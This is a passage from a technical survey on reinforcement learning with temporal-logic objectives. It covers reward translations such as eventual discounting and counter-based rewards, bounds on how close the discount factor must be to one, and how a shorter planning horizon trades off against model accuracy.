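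On this evidence, the discounted version is the best choice if the learner supports state-dependent discounts, and the sink is the best choice if it does not. The evidence covers only table-based Q-learning on small models, with three runs per setting. Users can repeat the comparison on other models with the tool that Hahn, Perez and colleagues describe in *Mungojerrie*. The tool includes reference implementations of the translations and a model checker.

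### Paying more for later visits

A run enters the sink with the same probability at every accepting transition. In Shao's (2025) thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, which builds on earlier work with Kwiatkowska, the reward depends on how many accepting visits the run has already made. A counter records these visits up to a limit K. When the counter is at n, the next accepting visit gives a reward of R_n, and the discount factor there is 1 − R_n. Other states give no reward and discount by γ.

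Matching the discount to the reward keeps the scheme faithful. Leaving γ aside, a run with N accepting visits earns

R_0 + (1 − R_0)R_1 + (1 − R_0)(1 − R_1)R_2 + ... = 1 − (1 − R_0)(1 − R_1)···(1 − R_(N−1)).

Each R_n acts as the probability of ending the run at that visit. Once the counter reaches K, the reward stays at R_K, so on a run with infinitely many visits the product shrinks to zero and the run earns 1. If all the rewards equal 1 − ζ, the formula reduces to 1 − ζ^N. When K = 0, this is Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme with γ_B = 1 − R_0.

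Shao's experiments use rewards that rise linearly from 0 to U = 0.1 as the counter goes from 0 to K, to avoid traps that look good early. In one test model, the cells next to the start count as accepting and are easy to find, but they lead to a dead end after about ten visits. With a constant reward of 0.1, ten visits are worth 1 − 0.9^10 = 0.65. With the rising reward and K = 10, they are worth 0.37, so a learner that finds the trap first can switch away from it more easily.

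Shao compared the scheme with three earlier methods, including those by Bozkurt and colleagues and by Hahn and colleagues, on three models with random transitions, and checked the learned strategies with a model checker. The new methods learned faster on all three. On a frozen-lake grid, the best of them found the optimal strategy after about 150,000 training steps, while the earlier methods had barely started to improve by 1,200,000. The translation helped, but it was not the main reason for the advantage over earlier methods. Much of the gain came from a separate technique that updates the value table for every automaton state after each step, as if the robot had been in each of them. On the office model, the largest of the three, learning converged in 96.8 seconds with the counter alone, 70.2 seconds with the extra updates alone, and 27.5 seconds with both.

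The settings in these experiments, U = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, suit the test models but are not safe defaults. Once the counter reaches its limit, the two-factor formula applies with γ_B = 0.9. A run that visits an accepting state every 11 steps is then worth 0.54, which is less than the value of a strategy that visits an accepting state at every step but fails 40% of the time. In a sensitivity test on the model with the trap, raising U to 0.5 or lowering γ to 0.9 prevented the learner from finding the optimal strategy, while U = 0.01 and γ = 0.995 did no harm. Changing K made little difference.

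### When speed matters as well

Eventual discounting ignores the time between accepting visits. The lazy robot from the charger example, which sets off only one time in a thousand, gets the same score of 1 as the robot that always goes, so a learner has no reason to prefer either. With the two-factor scheme at γ_B = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999, the robot that always goes scores 0.999 from an accepting state, and the lazy one 0.45. A user who wants the most reliable strategy, and the fastest among equally reliable ones, should therefore keep γ below one outside the accepting states, but close enough to one that it only breaks ties. This also avoids a problem with undiscounted states, which is that the value equations can have several solutions, although *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward* (2024) shows that dynamic programming can still find the right one.

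Some recent systems deliberately go back to the simple reward. Jackermeier and Abate do so because they want efficient strategies, and *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (2026) does so because ordinary discounting gave a better training signal in practice. The 2026 paper also subtracts 1 when a run enters a state from which it can no longer succeed. This helps the agent learn from failures, but it does not correct the ranking near γ = 1, because the one-off penalty stays the same size while the reward for frequent visits grows like 1/(1 − γ). With α = 0.75 and γ = 0.99, the penalty lowers the return of B from 75 to about 74.75, and A still earns only 50.25.

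The faithful translations have the problem of a weak training signal. Under eventual discounting, *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic* (2024) notes, the agent receives no feedback until it first reaches an accepting state, which may take a long sequence of correct moves. But a user can strengthen the signal without changing which strategy is optimal. That paper uses the automaton to estimate how promising each of its states is, and adds small rewards for progress in a form that preserves the optimal strategy. Voloshin and colleagues, like Shao, reuse each observed step for every automaton state, which leaves the eventual-discounting objective unchanged. In Voloshin and colleagues' experiments, this clearly sped up learning in all but one environment.

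## How close to one the discount factor must be

Optimizing a faithful reward translation yields the strategy most likely to satisfy the objective, provided the discount factor is close enough to one. How close depends on the environment. A user who accepts a satisfaction probability one percentage point below the maximum can often work out a sufficient discount factor from how long the task takes. Guaranteeing the maximum may require a discount factor that differs from one by no more than a billionth, even in a model with ten states.

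### No value works in every environment

Suppose again that a robot can reach its goal by a slow route, which never fails, or by a fast route, which succeeds with probability p. If the slow route takes d more steps, the fast route has the higher discounted value whenever γ^d < p, that is, whenever

d > log p / log γ.

For any γ below one that a user fixes in advance and any p above zero, a large enough d satisfies this condition and makes the fast route optimal. With p = 0.01, 459 extra steps are enough at γ = 0.99, and 46,050 at γ = 0.9999. The optimal strategy then fails in 99 runs out of 100, although the slow route never fails.

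Changing the reward does not help if rewards are bounded and depend only on the labels seen so far. Let V_k be the discounted return of a run that first reaches the goal at step k, and V_∞ the return of a run that never does. The two runs have the same labels before step k, so only their later rewards can differ, and discounting makes V_k tend to V_∞ as k grows. But V_1 must be larger than V_∞, since otherwise staying put could be optimal for a robot one step from its goal. The fast route, which reaches the goal at step 1 with probability p and otherwise never does, is then worth V_∞ + p(V_1 − V_∞). This is a fixed amount above V_∞, so a long enough slow route is worth less.

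Similar reasoning applies to G safe. A run that first becomes unsafe at a very late step has nearly the same return as a run that stays safe forever. A strategy that is certain to fail, but late enough, therefore has a higher expected return than one that fails at step 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise never fails. Yet the first strategy satisfies the objective with probability 0, and the second with probability 0.99.

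The formal theorem comes from Alur, Bansal and colleagues' *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues' *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (2026) restates it as the result that safety and reachability objectives have no exact structural representation as discounted rewards. A user who knows the transition probabilities can still choose a γ that suits one particular environment.

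The proof above relies on uniform continuity. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for any tolerance, some finite number of opening steps fixes every run's score to within that tolerance. Discounted returns have this property, but F goal does not, because a run that has not reached the goal after a million steps may still reach it. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) prove that an algorithm can learn a near-optimal strategy for any uniformly continuous objective from a number of samples that it can bound in advance. They apply this result to Bozkurt and colleagues' two-factor scheme. With a discount factor of 0.99999 outside the accepting states, the first 460,000 or so steps fix that scheme's score to within 0.01. Yang and colleagues call objectives that stand in for a formula in this way "LTL-in-the-limit" objectives.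 The best strategy for such an objective becomes the best strategy for the formula only in a limit of the parameters, which no actual setting reaches.

The impossibility argument relies on discounting every step. Eventual discounting, which discounts only at accepting states, ranks strategies for F goal correctly at every γ, because runs that never reach the goal visit no accepting states and all runs that reach it earn the same total reward. The argument still applies to G safe under eventual discounting, because every safe step is a visit to an accepting state and is therefore discounted.

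The argument for F goal also depends on randomness in the environment. In a deterministic environment, a deterministic strategy either reaches the goal at some step k and earns γ^k, or never reaches it and earns 0. Since γ^k is positive for every γ above 0, a strategy with the highest return reaches the goal whenever that is possible. This can fail only because of limited numerical precision. At γ = 0.9 and k = 10,000, the return is about 10^−458, which standard double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero.

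### Accepting a small loss

Exact preservation guarantees that every discounted-optimal strategy has the highest possible satisfaction probability, while approximate preservation allows a shortfall of up to some tolerance ε.

When the objective is to reach a goal and arriving at step k earns a reward of γ^k, the approximate guarantee follows from three inequalities. Let p* be the highest possible satisfaction probability, and let T* be the step at which successful runs reach the goal under a strategy that attains p* (the quickest one, if there are several). Let p be the satisfaction probability of a discounted-optimal strategy.

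1. p is at least the discounted value of the discounted-optimal strategy, because a successful run contributes at most 1 to that value.
2. That value is at least the discounted value of the most reliable strategy, because no strategy has a higher one.
3. The most reliable strategy's value is at least p* − (1 − γ)·p*·E[T*], because γ^T is never below 1 − (1 − γ)T.

Since p* is at most 1, together they give

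p* − p ≤ (1 − γ)·E[T*].

If successful runs of the most reliable strategy take 100 steps on average and the user accepts a loss of 0.01, γ = 0.9999 is enough. This holds for any number of states and competing strategies. The table gives sufficient values for other cases.

| E[T*] | Loss at most 0.1 | Loss at most 0.01 | Loss at most 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.9999 |
| 100 steps | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 0.99999 |
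| 10,000 steps | 0.99999 | 0.999999 | 0.9999999 |

The effective horizon should be E[T*]/ε, the length of the task divided by the acceptable loss. A horizon that matches the length of the task is much too short. At γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps, and a one-step route that succeeds 37% of the time beats a 100-step route that always succeeds.

The bound is nearly tight. When the slow route takes 100 steps and the fast route takes one step with a 10% risk of failure, the fast route stays optimal up to γ ≈ 0.9989. At that value, the bound on the loss is 0.106 and the actual loss is 0.1.

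A user does not know E[T*] before solving the problem, but the inequalities still hold if any other strategy replaces the most reliable one. Suppose an existing controller reaches the goal in 95% of runs, and its successful runs take 200 steps on average. A discounted-optimal strategy at γ = 0.9999 then succeeds with probability at least 0.95 × (1 − 0.02) = 0.931. If the solver returns a strategy whose discounted value is within η of the best, the guaranteed probability falls by η.

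Training often runs in episodes that stop after at most H steps. If an episode also stops as soon as it succeeds or fails, *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* shows that the discounted value of every strategy lies within ξ of its satisfaction probability, provided that

γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H).

By the same inequalities, a discounted-optimal strategy then loses at most ξ. For H = 1,000 and ξ = 0.01, γ has to be about 0.99999. This is stricter than necessary if successful runs usually end well before the cap. With an average of 100 steps, γ = 0.9999 is enough under the earlier bound. An episodic learner can also avoid the problem by setting γ = 1, since the return stays finite. The paper's experiments used 0.99 and 1. At 0.99, a 100-step success has a discounted value of about 0.37, compared with its true value of 1.

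If every episode lasts exactly H steps and the reward comes at the end, discounting does not change the ranking of strategies, but it multiplies the differences between their returns by γ^H. At γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000, a difference of 0.1 in satisfaction probability becomes a difference of about 0.000004 in return. The paper makes this point for several agents with separate objectives. Discounting leaves their exact equilibria unchanged, but any gain from deviating shrinks to γ^H times its undiscounted size, so the tolerance for stopping training has to shrink in the same proportion.

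### Losing nothing

The approximation bound becomes an exact guarantee if the user knows the gap Δ between the highest satisfaction probability and the next highest. A loss smaller than Δ must be zero, so any γ above 1 − Δ/E[T*] is enough. For a 100-step route that always succeeds and a one-step route that fails 1% of the time, this gives 0.9999, almost exactly the switch point. But few users know Δ before solving the problem, and it can be tiny.

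Allamigeon and colleagues give a bound that requires neither Δ nor E[T*]. It uses three numbers that anyone can read off the model:

- n is the number of states (of the product MDP, if there is an automaton);
- M is a common denominator of all the transition probabilities, so that each of them is a whole number divided by M;
- W is the largest absolute value of a reward, when all rewards are whole numbers.

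If a modeller writes every probability with two decimals, M is 100. If the probabilities are observed frequencies, M can be unexpectedly large. For example, 997 trials of one action and 1,009 of another may require a common denominator of 997 × 1,009 = 1,005,973. Any bound must depend on some such number, because the number of states alone is not enough. In the two-route problem, reducing the fast route's risk can move the switch point arbitrarily close to one without adding a state.

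The bound applies to the Blackwell threshold, written as an interest rate ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, which is near zero when γ is near one. The proof shows that a positive root of a certain polynomial cannot be too close to zero.

1. At the threshold, the gain from changing a Blackwell-optimal strategy in one state is zero. Clearing the denominators turns this gain into a polynomial in ρ with whole-number coefficients.
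2. The polynomial has degree at most n − 1, and none of its coefficients exceeds K = 2W·M^(n−1)·C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋) in absolute value. Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The factor M^(n−1) appears because the coefficients are sums of products of up to n − 1 numerators.
3. Cancel any common factor of ρ, so that the constant coefficient is not zero. As a whole number, it is then at least 1 in absolute value. If ρ is below 1/(2K), all the other terms together add up to less than 1, so they cannot cancel it. A positive root is therefore at least 1/(2K).

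The last step is an old result of Cauchy's. It gives, for the threshold ρ,

1/ρ ≤ 4W·M^(n−1)·C(n+1, ⌊(n+1)/2⌋).

The left-hand side is one less than the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ), so the bound says how long a horizon is always sufficient.

Allamigeon and colleagues also construct a chain of states that shows how long a horizon can be necessary. In terms of earnings instead of costs, it works like this. At the start, an agent can rest for nothing or pay 2W − 1 for an attempt. An attempt succeeds if n − 1 moves in a row go well, each with probability 1/M, and any failure sends the agent back to the start. After a success the agent earns 1 per step forever. An attempt therefore costs 2W − 1 and succeeds with probability 1/M^(n−1), while the prize is worth roughly one effective horizon. Trying pays off only if the horizon is long enough to make up for the odds, which gives

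1/ρ ≥ (2W − 1)·M^(n−1).

| n | M | Horizon the chain requires (W = 1) | Horizon that always suffices (W = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 512 | 9.5 × 10^5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10^9 | 1.8 × 10^12 |
| 10 | 100 | 10^18 | 1.8 × 10^21 |
| 20 | 10 | 10^19 | 1.4 × 10^25 |

Double-precision numbers just below one are about 10^−16 apart, so in the last two rows such arithmetic cannot even represent a sufficient discount factor. (A program could store 1 − γ instead, but the computation would still have to be accurate at that scale.)

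Reaching a goal, a temporal objective with no payments or earnings, can require a discount factor almost as close to one as the chain does. Suppose a robot can either take a risky action, which reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends in a pit, or enter a corridor of seven places. Each move in the corridor succeeds with probability 0.1, and a failed move sends the robot back to the first place. The corridor leads to the goal with certainty, but takes about 11 million steps on average. This model has ten states and M = 10, and the risky action stays optimal until 1 − γ falls to about 10^−8.

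Most models are much less extreme than this. The original two-route problem has 12 states and M = 10, and W is 1 if the robot receives a reward of 1 for every step at the goal. The general bound gives a horizon of 6.9 × 10^14 steps, whereas the true threshold of 0.988 corresponds to about 85 steps. A discount factor taken from the bound would be correct but would require far too much computation, so the bound is mainly useful in theory. It guarantees that a sufficient discount factor exists and that the number of digits needed to write it grows only moderately with the size of the model.

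The bound and the chain share the factor M^(n−1). They differ mostly by the binomial coefficient, which grows roughly like 2^n. Allamigeon and colleagues describe finding an example that also needs this coefficient as an important open problem. They prove that their limits on the polynomial's degree and coefficients are essentially the best possible, so better bounds will need extra structure in the model or a different kind of proof.

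The lower and upper bounds on the required horizon are much closer together than before. Hard examples from earlier work required a horizon that grew only like 2^(n/3). For the upper bound, Grand-Clément and Petrik compared all pairs of strategies, which led to polynomials with coefficients of up to 2Wn·4^n·M^(2n). For n = M = 10 and W = 1, that is about 2 × 10^27, compared with 9 × 10^11 for the new polynomials. Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz published a bound earlier in 2026 that gives a sufficient horizon of about 9 × 10^28 steps for the same model, so the new horizon is shorter by a factor of roughly 10^16.

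### Deterministic environments

With M = 1, the factor M^(n−1) equals 1 and the chain is no longer a hard case. For reaching a goal, any discount factor above 0 is enough, as shown earlier. It may not be enough for other rewards, for example when a robot earns a reward at each stop of a patrol and has to choose between circuits.

Every run under a memoryless strategy in a deterministic environment ends in a cycle. Suppose the alternative to doing nothing is a cycle that pays the whole numbers c_0, c_1, ..., c_h in turn. The cycle is worth more than doing nothing exactly when

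c_0 + c_1γ + c_2γ² + ... + c_hγ^h > 0.

The Blackwell threshold is therefore this polynomial's largest root below 1. The question of how close γ must be to 1 is then the same as the number-theoretic question of how close to 1 a root of a polynomial with small integer coefficients can be without equaling 1.

For a fixed W, the best known upper bound on log(1/ρ) grows like √n·log n. In the other direction, Allamigeon and colleagues construct deterministic models, for infinitely many n, with

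1/ρ > W·exp(c·(n log n)^(1/3)),

where c is a positive constant. A sufficient horizon thus grows more slowly than exponentially in n, but in the worst case faster than any power of n. The exponents, about n^(1/2) and n^(1/3), leave a gap that Allamigeon and colleagues expect to be hard to close, because that probably means solving an open problem about polynomials. The constants are unspecified, so the results say how the threshold scales but give no number for a particular model. For that, the general bound with M = 1 is available, and if W is extremely large it is also the best one known.

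Allamigeon and colleagues also correct an error that affects bounds of this kind. A 1995 theorem by Dubickas limits how close a polynomial's root can be to 1, using the polynomial's Mahler measure, which is the absolute value of its leading coefficient times the absolute values of all roots larger than 1 in absolute value. The original statement omitted the necessary condition that the logarithm of the measure be smaller than the polynomial's degree. Dubickas acknowledged the condition in 1998, but Gaubert, Grand-Clément and Katz relied on the version without it. The corrected theorem adds a weaker inequality for the cases that the condition excludes. The corrected bound is always worse than the one from Cauchy's argument for models with random transitions, but it is among the best available for deterministic models with moderate rewards.

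### When only reliability matters

A Blackwell-optimal strategy also breaks ties between equally reliable strategies, and this can push the threshold closer to one.

Suppose one strategy always reaches the goal at step 100, and another reaches it at step 1 or step 200 with equal probability. The second is half a step slower on average, but it has the higher discounted value until γ reaches about 0.9999, the Blackwell threshold for these two strategies. A user who cares only about reliability can use any discount factor, because both strategies always reach the goal.

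For such a user, average reward is the relevant criterion. If the robot receives a reward of 1 for every step at the goal and never leaves it, the average reward per step equals the satisfaction probability. The average-optimality threshold is the smallest discount factor above which every discounted-optimal strategy also has the highest average reward. It is never above the Blackwell threshold, and for this reward, any discount factor above it is enough for exact preservation. This is also true for the sink translation with a fixed ζ if the sink gives a reward of 1 at every step, but not for a translation that rewards every accepting visit. With that reward, a strategy can have the highest average reward without having the highest satisfaction probability.

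In deterministic environments the difference is large. Allamigeon and colleagues obtain, for average optimality,

1/ρ ≤ 4W·C(n+1, 3),

which grows only like n³. For 100 states and W = 1 this is 666,600, whereas the explicit bound for the Blackwell threshold is about 8 × 10^29. If ties should also go to the strategy with the better early rewards, which for a goal means the faster one, C(n+1, 4) replaces C(n+1, 3) and the bound rises to about 16 million.

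The improvement is small with random transitions, because the factor M^(n−1) stays and only the binomial coefficient gets smaller, from 1,716 to 286 in the two-route problem. A better proof cannot remove that factor in general. In the hard chain, the average reward is 0 for resting and 1 for trying, so the average-optimality threshold is as close to one as the Blackwell threshold. Still, this is the first bound of its kind in terms of n, M and W that covers reachability problems with random transitions. Earlier bounds assumed that each strategy has only one set of states in which a run can end up for good, an assumption that a model with both a goal and a pit violates.

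### Discounting by visits

The bound on the discount factor for reaching a goal depends on how long the best strategy takes to get there. When a translation discounts only at accepting states, time has no effect, and the risk is that a run collects a lot of reward before failing.

Suppose one strategy always makes 1,000 accepting visits and then fails the objective. A second strategy satisfies the objective with probability 0.5 and makes no accepting visits on its failing runs. Under eventual discounting, their values multiplied by 1 − γ are 1 − γ^1000 and 0.5. The first strategy has the higher value until γ^1000 rises to 0.5, at γ ≈ 0.9993. If the second strategy instead satisfies the objective with probability p, it has the higher value once γ exceeds (1 − p)^(1/1000).

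| Satisfaction probability of the alternative | γ at which it overtakes the strategy that always fails |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9954 |
| 0.9 | 0.9977 |
| 0.5 | 0.9993 |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 |

An objective that is hard to satisfy needs a discount factor closer to one, even if the failing runs look the same as before.

Voloshin and colleagues turn this into a general guarantee. Let O_π be the average number of accepting visits that strategy π makes on runs that fail. A failing run with k visits scores 1 − γ^k, which is at most k·log(1/γ), where log is the natural logarithm. A strategy's score is therefore never below its satisfaction probability and never more than log(1/γ)·O_π above it. From this they derive that a strategy with the highest score loses at most

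2·log(1/γ)·sup O_π,

where sup O_π is the least upper bound of O_π over all strategies under consideration. If it is 1,000 and the acceptable loss is 0.01, γ has to be about 0.999995. The factor 2 is in fact unnecessary. Since the error goes only one way, the score of the most reliable strategy is at least its satisfaction probability, and only the chosen strategy can have an inflated score. This halves the bound, so 0.99999 is enough.

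The guarantee is meaningful only if sup O_π is finite, as it is for the memoryless deterministic strategies of a finite product MDP. It is enough to consider these strategies, because one of them always has the highest score. If randomised strategies are included, the supremum can be infinite even in a small model. For example, a robot at an accepting state might be able to stay or leave for a dead end. If it leaves with probability q at each step, it makes about 1/q accepting visits before it fails, and this number grows without limit as q approaches zero. An exact solver can avoid such strategies, but a learner that stops early may end up with one.

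For continuous states or actions, sup O_π may be infinite. Voloshin and colleagues point out that a computer's finite precision leaves only finitely many strategies, so the bound always applies in practice, but sup O_π can still be far too large to give a useful γ. Small finite models can have the same problem. If a patrol breaks down only after nine consecutive faults, each with probability 1/10, it completes about a billion rounds first. For a loss of 0.01, even the halved bound then requires 1 − γ to be about 10^−11.

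For safety, every safe step is an accepting visit, so O_π is the average time to failure on runs that fail. Chakraborty and colleagues show that a discounted penalty for becoming unsafe also approximates the probability of staying safe when the controller observes only part of the state, although the strategy can affect how close to one the discount factor must be.

Many learning algorithms discount every step by γ on top of the discount at accepting states, and then both sources of error are present. Take the sink translation, where each accepting visit ends the run with probability 1 − ζ, and let g be the average number of steps between accepting visits under the most reliable strategy. Its satisfying runs take about g/(1 − ζ) steps to reach the sink. Combining the bound for reaching a goal with the bound for failing runs gives a total loss of at most about

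(1 − ζ)·sup O_π + (1 − γ)·g/(1 − ζ).

Raising ζ reduces the first term but increases the second. With 1,000 visits before failure and 100 steps between visits, keeping each term at 0.01 requires 1 − ζ = 10^−5 and 1 − γ = 10^−9. To halve the acceptable loss, the user must halve 1 − ζ and divide 1 − γ by four.

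## Planning horizons and the cost of looking further ahead

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), converts a discount factor into a number of steps. It is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + ..., and the average length of a run that stops with probability 1 − γ at every step. A horizon comfortably longer than the task is often still too short to favour the more reliable strategy. Lengthening the horizon slows both planning and learning, and with little data it can produce a worse strategy.

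### Where the weight runs out

The effective horizon is not a hard limit. Steps after the first N carry a share γ^N of the total weight, and for N = 1/(1−γ) that share is still about 37%. To find the point beyond which events hardly matter, choose a tolerance ε and solve γ^N = ε, which gives the cut-off

N = log ε / log γ.

If a run's value lies between 0 and 1, as it does with a single reward on arrival, events after the cut-off step N change that value by at most ε. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, N is about 458 steps, more than four times the effective horizon.

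| γ | Effective horizon | Cut-off for ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 228 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 458 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 4,603 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 46,049 |

If a strategy can earn a reward of 1 at every step, the discounted rewards after the first N steps can add up to γ^N/(1−γ). The cut-off, where this total falls to ε, is then N = log(ε(1−γ)) / log γ, or about 916 steps for γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01.

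### A horizon longer than the task can still be too short

A common rule of thumb is to choose a discount factor whose effective horizon exceeds the length of the task. In the two-route problem, γ = 0.98 gives a horizon of 50 steps, five times the length of the slow route. The slow route still has a lower value than the fast one, 0.817 against 0.882.

The rule does not account for how small the difference in reliability is. By the earlier approximation for the switch point, the horizon must exceed roughly the number of extra steps divided by the relative loss of success probability. Here that is 9/0.1 = 90 steps, and the exact figure is 86. The approximation never underestimates the horizon needed for two such routes, because (1 − r)^(1/d) is at most 1 − r/d for a relative loss r and d extra steps.

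Some rules in current use set a horizon shorter than the task. *XQCfD* (2026), a paper on speeding up reinforcement learning with prior data, sets the effective horizon to one fifth of the episode length and keeps γ between 0.95 and 0.995. For a 100-step episode, this gives γ = 0.95. If the only reward were for reaching a goal, a strategy certain to reach it at step 100 would have a lower expected discounted return than one that reaches it at step 1 with a probability of 0.7%. The heuristic may work well for tasks that give reward throughout the episode, but it is unsafe for a temporal objective with one reward at the end.

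Gathering information before acting creates the same conflict between delay and reliability. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares an agent that values information with one that plans only for reward. On two tasks that require several observations, the agents behaved identically at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the information-seeking agent succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points on one task and 22 on the other. On a third task, with a single observation action, both agents succeeded at least 99% of the time at every γ tested. An extra observation that delays the final reward by one step is worthwhile at γ = 0.95 only if it raises the success probability by about 5% in relative terms. At γ = 0.99, the required increase is about 1%.

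The right discount factor also depends on what counts as a step. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains language models with a discounted reward for correct answers, where each reasoning token (a word or piece of a word) is a step. Suppose 2,000 extra tokens raise a model's accuracy from 81% to 90%. The relative loss from skipping them is 10%, so the horizon should be about 20,000 tokens, which means γ = 0.99995. The paper discounts only the reasoning tokens, so the discount doesn't reward shortening the final answer or dropping required formatting.

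### Why less data can favour a shorter horizon

These calculations assume that the planner knows the transition probabilities. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies a planner that estimates them from data and then treats the estimates as exact. It distinguishes the evaluation discount factor γ_eval, which defines how good a strategy really is, from the planning discount factor γ, which the planner uses. With a perfect model, the only reason to set γ below γ_eval is to save computation, but with an estimated model, a lower γ can also give a strategy that performs better at γ_eval.

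Their explanation is overfitting. A planner with a long horizon chooses among many candidate strategies, and some of them look good only because of errors in the estimates. To make this precise, Jiang and colleagues fix the rewards and count the strategies that are optimal for at least one possible set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, so there is one such strategy, barring ties. Raising γ never removes a strategy from this set. Near γ = 1 the set contains at least A^(S−2) strategies, where S is the number of states and A the number of actions, provided the best immediate reward is not the same in every state. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic memoryless strategies.

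The set never shrinks as γ rises, because slowing down a model has the same effect on the ranking of strategies as discounting more heavily. A model can be slowed down by giving every action some extra probability of leaving the state unchanged. A strategy that is optimal at a low γ is therefore also optimal at any higher γ for a suitably slowed-down model.

Jiang and colleagues then bound the planning loss, which is the value at γ_eval that the planner gives up by not having the truly optimal strategy. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R, and the planner has n samples of every action in every state. With probability at least 1 − η, the loss is at most

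R·[1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ)] + (2R/(1−γ)²)·√(log(2·S·A·K/η) / (2n)),

where K is the number of candidate strategies at γ. The first term is the difference between the two effective horizons, and it falls as γ rises. The second is the loss from the estimated model. It grows with the square of the planning horizon, so doubling the horizon requires at least 16 times as many samples to keep this term the same.

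The bound is far too loose to use for choosing γ. For ten states, two actions, γ_eval = 0.99, η = 0.05 and K = 1,024, it is lowest at a horizon of about 10 steps with 10,000 samples per action, and at about 96 steps with a million samples per action.

In the experiments, much less data was enough for a longer horizon to help. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs with ten states and two actions, where each action could lead to any of five next states. For each MDP they drew many datasets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories, each ten steps long, and planned with discount factors from 0 to 0.99. They evaluated every strategy in the true MDP at γ_eval = 0.99. On average, the best planning discount factor was between roughly 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data.

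No single discount factor did best at every dataset size. Choosing γ by cross-validation performed nearly as well as the best fixed factor at each size. This method computes a strategy from part of the data and evaluates it on a model built from the rest. Jiang and colleagues warn that the evaluation is biased when the held-out part is small.

A related effect appears when a planner searches a limited number of steps ahead. *HaM-World* (2026) varies the search depth of a planner that uses a learned model, without retraining the model. The best depth was between 6 and 14 steps on all four control tasks. On three of the tasks, the return at a depth of 20 was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the planner's normal depth of 6. Planning at a depth of 20 also took several times as much computation.

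### Discounting as regularisation

Later papers treat a lower discount factor as a form of regularisation, which limits overfitting by favouring simpler solutions. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows that, for some learning algorithms, lowering γ is equivalent to penalising large value estimates. In small models with a table of values, a lower γ performed about as well as L2 regularisation, a standard penalty on the size of a model's parameters.

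*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that lowering the discount factor has the same effect on the optimal strategy as adding random jumps to the model. Suppose that at every step, with probability ε, the system jumps to a state drawn uniformly at random. The expected value after a jump doesn't depend on the chosen action, so jumps add the same constant to the value of every action and don't change which is best. The optimal strategy is therefore the same as in the original model with the discount factor (1 − ε)γ. For example, planning with a discount factor of 0.9 gives the same strategy as planning with 0.99 in a model where the system jumps to a random state about once every 11 steps.

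Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, measure the loss against the Blackwell-optimal strategy. They split it into a bias, caused by planning with a discount factor below the Blackwell threshold, and a variance, caused by the estimated model. Both parts of their bound are small when actions have little influence on the next state or when all states have similar values, so planning with a short horizon loses little in these cases. If actions have no influence on later states, γ = 0 is enough. Their results also suggest that a short horizon can help when the agent observes only part of the state.

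Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the claim that high discount factors make learning harder, though not always because data is scarce. *AdaGamma* (2026) summarises earlier findings that a large γ requires reliable estimates of distant rewards, which are hard to get from noisy or sparse data. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that, with neural networks, a factor below one generally gives much steadier performance than γ = 1, even when the objective is undiscounted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trains an agent to tune a search algorithm while it runs. Larger discount factors helped the agent plan over long runs but made training less stable, and the agent learned most effectively with a redesigned reward and γ kept at 0.99.

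### Whether the argument holds for satisfaction probability

The case for a shorter horizon is much weaker when the aim is to maximise satisfaction probability. One reason is that Jiang and colleagues' bound becomes uninformative in this setting. Satisfaction probability is undiscounted, so the relevant case is γ_eval tending to one. If we multiply the bound by 1 − γ_eval, so that the highest possible value is R, the first term becomes R(γ_eval − γ)/(1 − γ). For any fixed γ, this term tends to R, so the bound allows a loss as large as the highest possible value.

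In the random MDPs used in the experiments, bad decisions also rarely had lasting effects, because every action had five possible next states. But temporal objectives often involve mistakes that no later action can repair, such as falling into a pit. By the equivalence with random jumps, planning the two-route problem with γ = 0.95 instead of 0.99 is like assuming that the robot jumps to a random state about once every 25 steps. Under that assumption, the robot soon gets out of the pit, so the risk of falling in matters less.

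A lower γ favours fast strategies, which helps only if they are also the more reliable ones. Suppose a planner tries a fast route and a slow route 20 times each, and the slow route takes 50 steps longer. One route succeeds with probability 0.95 and the other with 0.9. The table gives the probability that the planner picks the less reliable route, both when that is the fast route and when it is the slow one.

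| Planning factor | Fast route is more reliable | Slow route is more reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Just below 1 | 17% | 39% |
| 0.99 | almost 0% | almost 100% |

With γ just below one, the planner picks the route with more observed successes and uses speed to break ties. At γ = 0.99, the 50 extra steps reduce the slow route's value by about 40%, so sampling errors hardly ever change the choice, but most of the evidence about reliability has no effect either. A user who knows that longer plans tend to go wrong in ways the model doesn't capture may want this preference for speed. Otherwise, the choice should be based on the observed successes.

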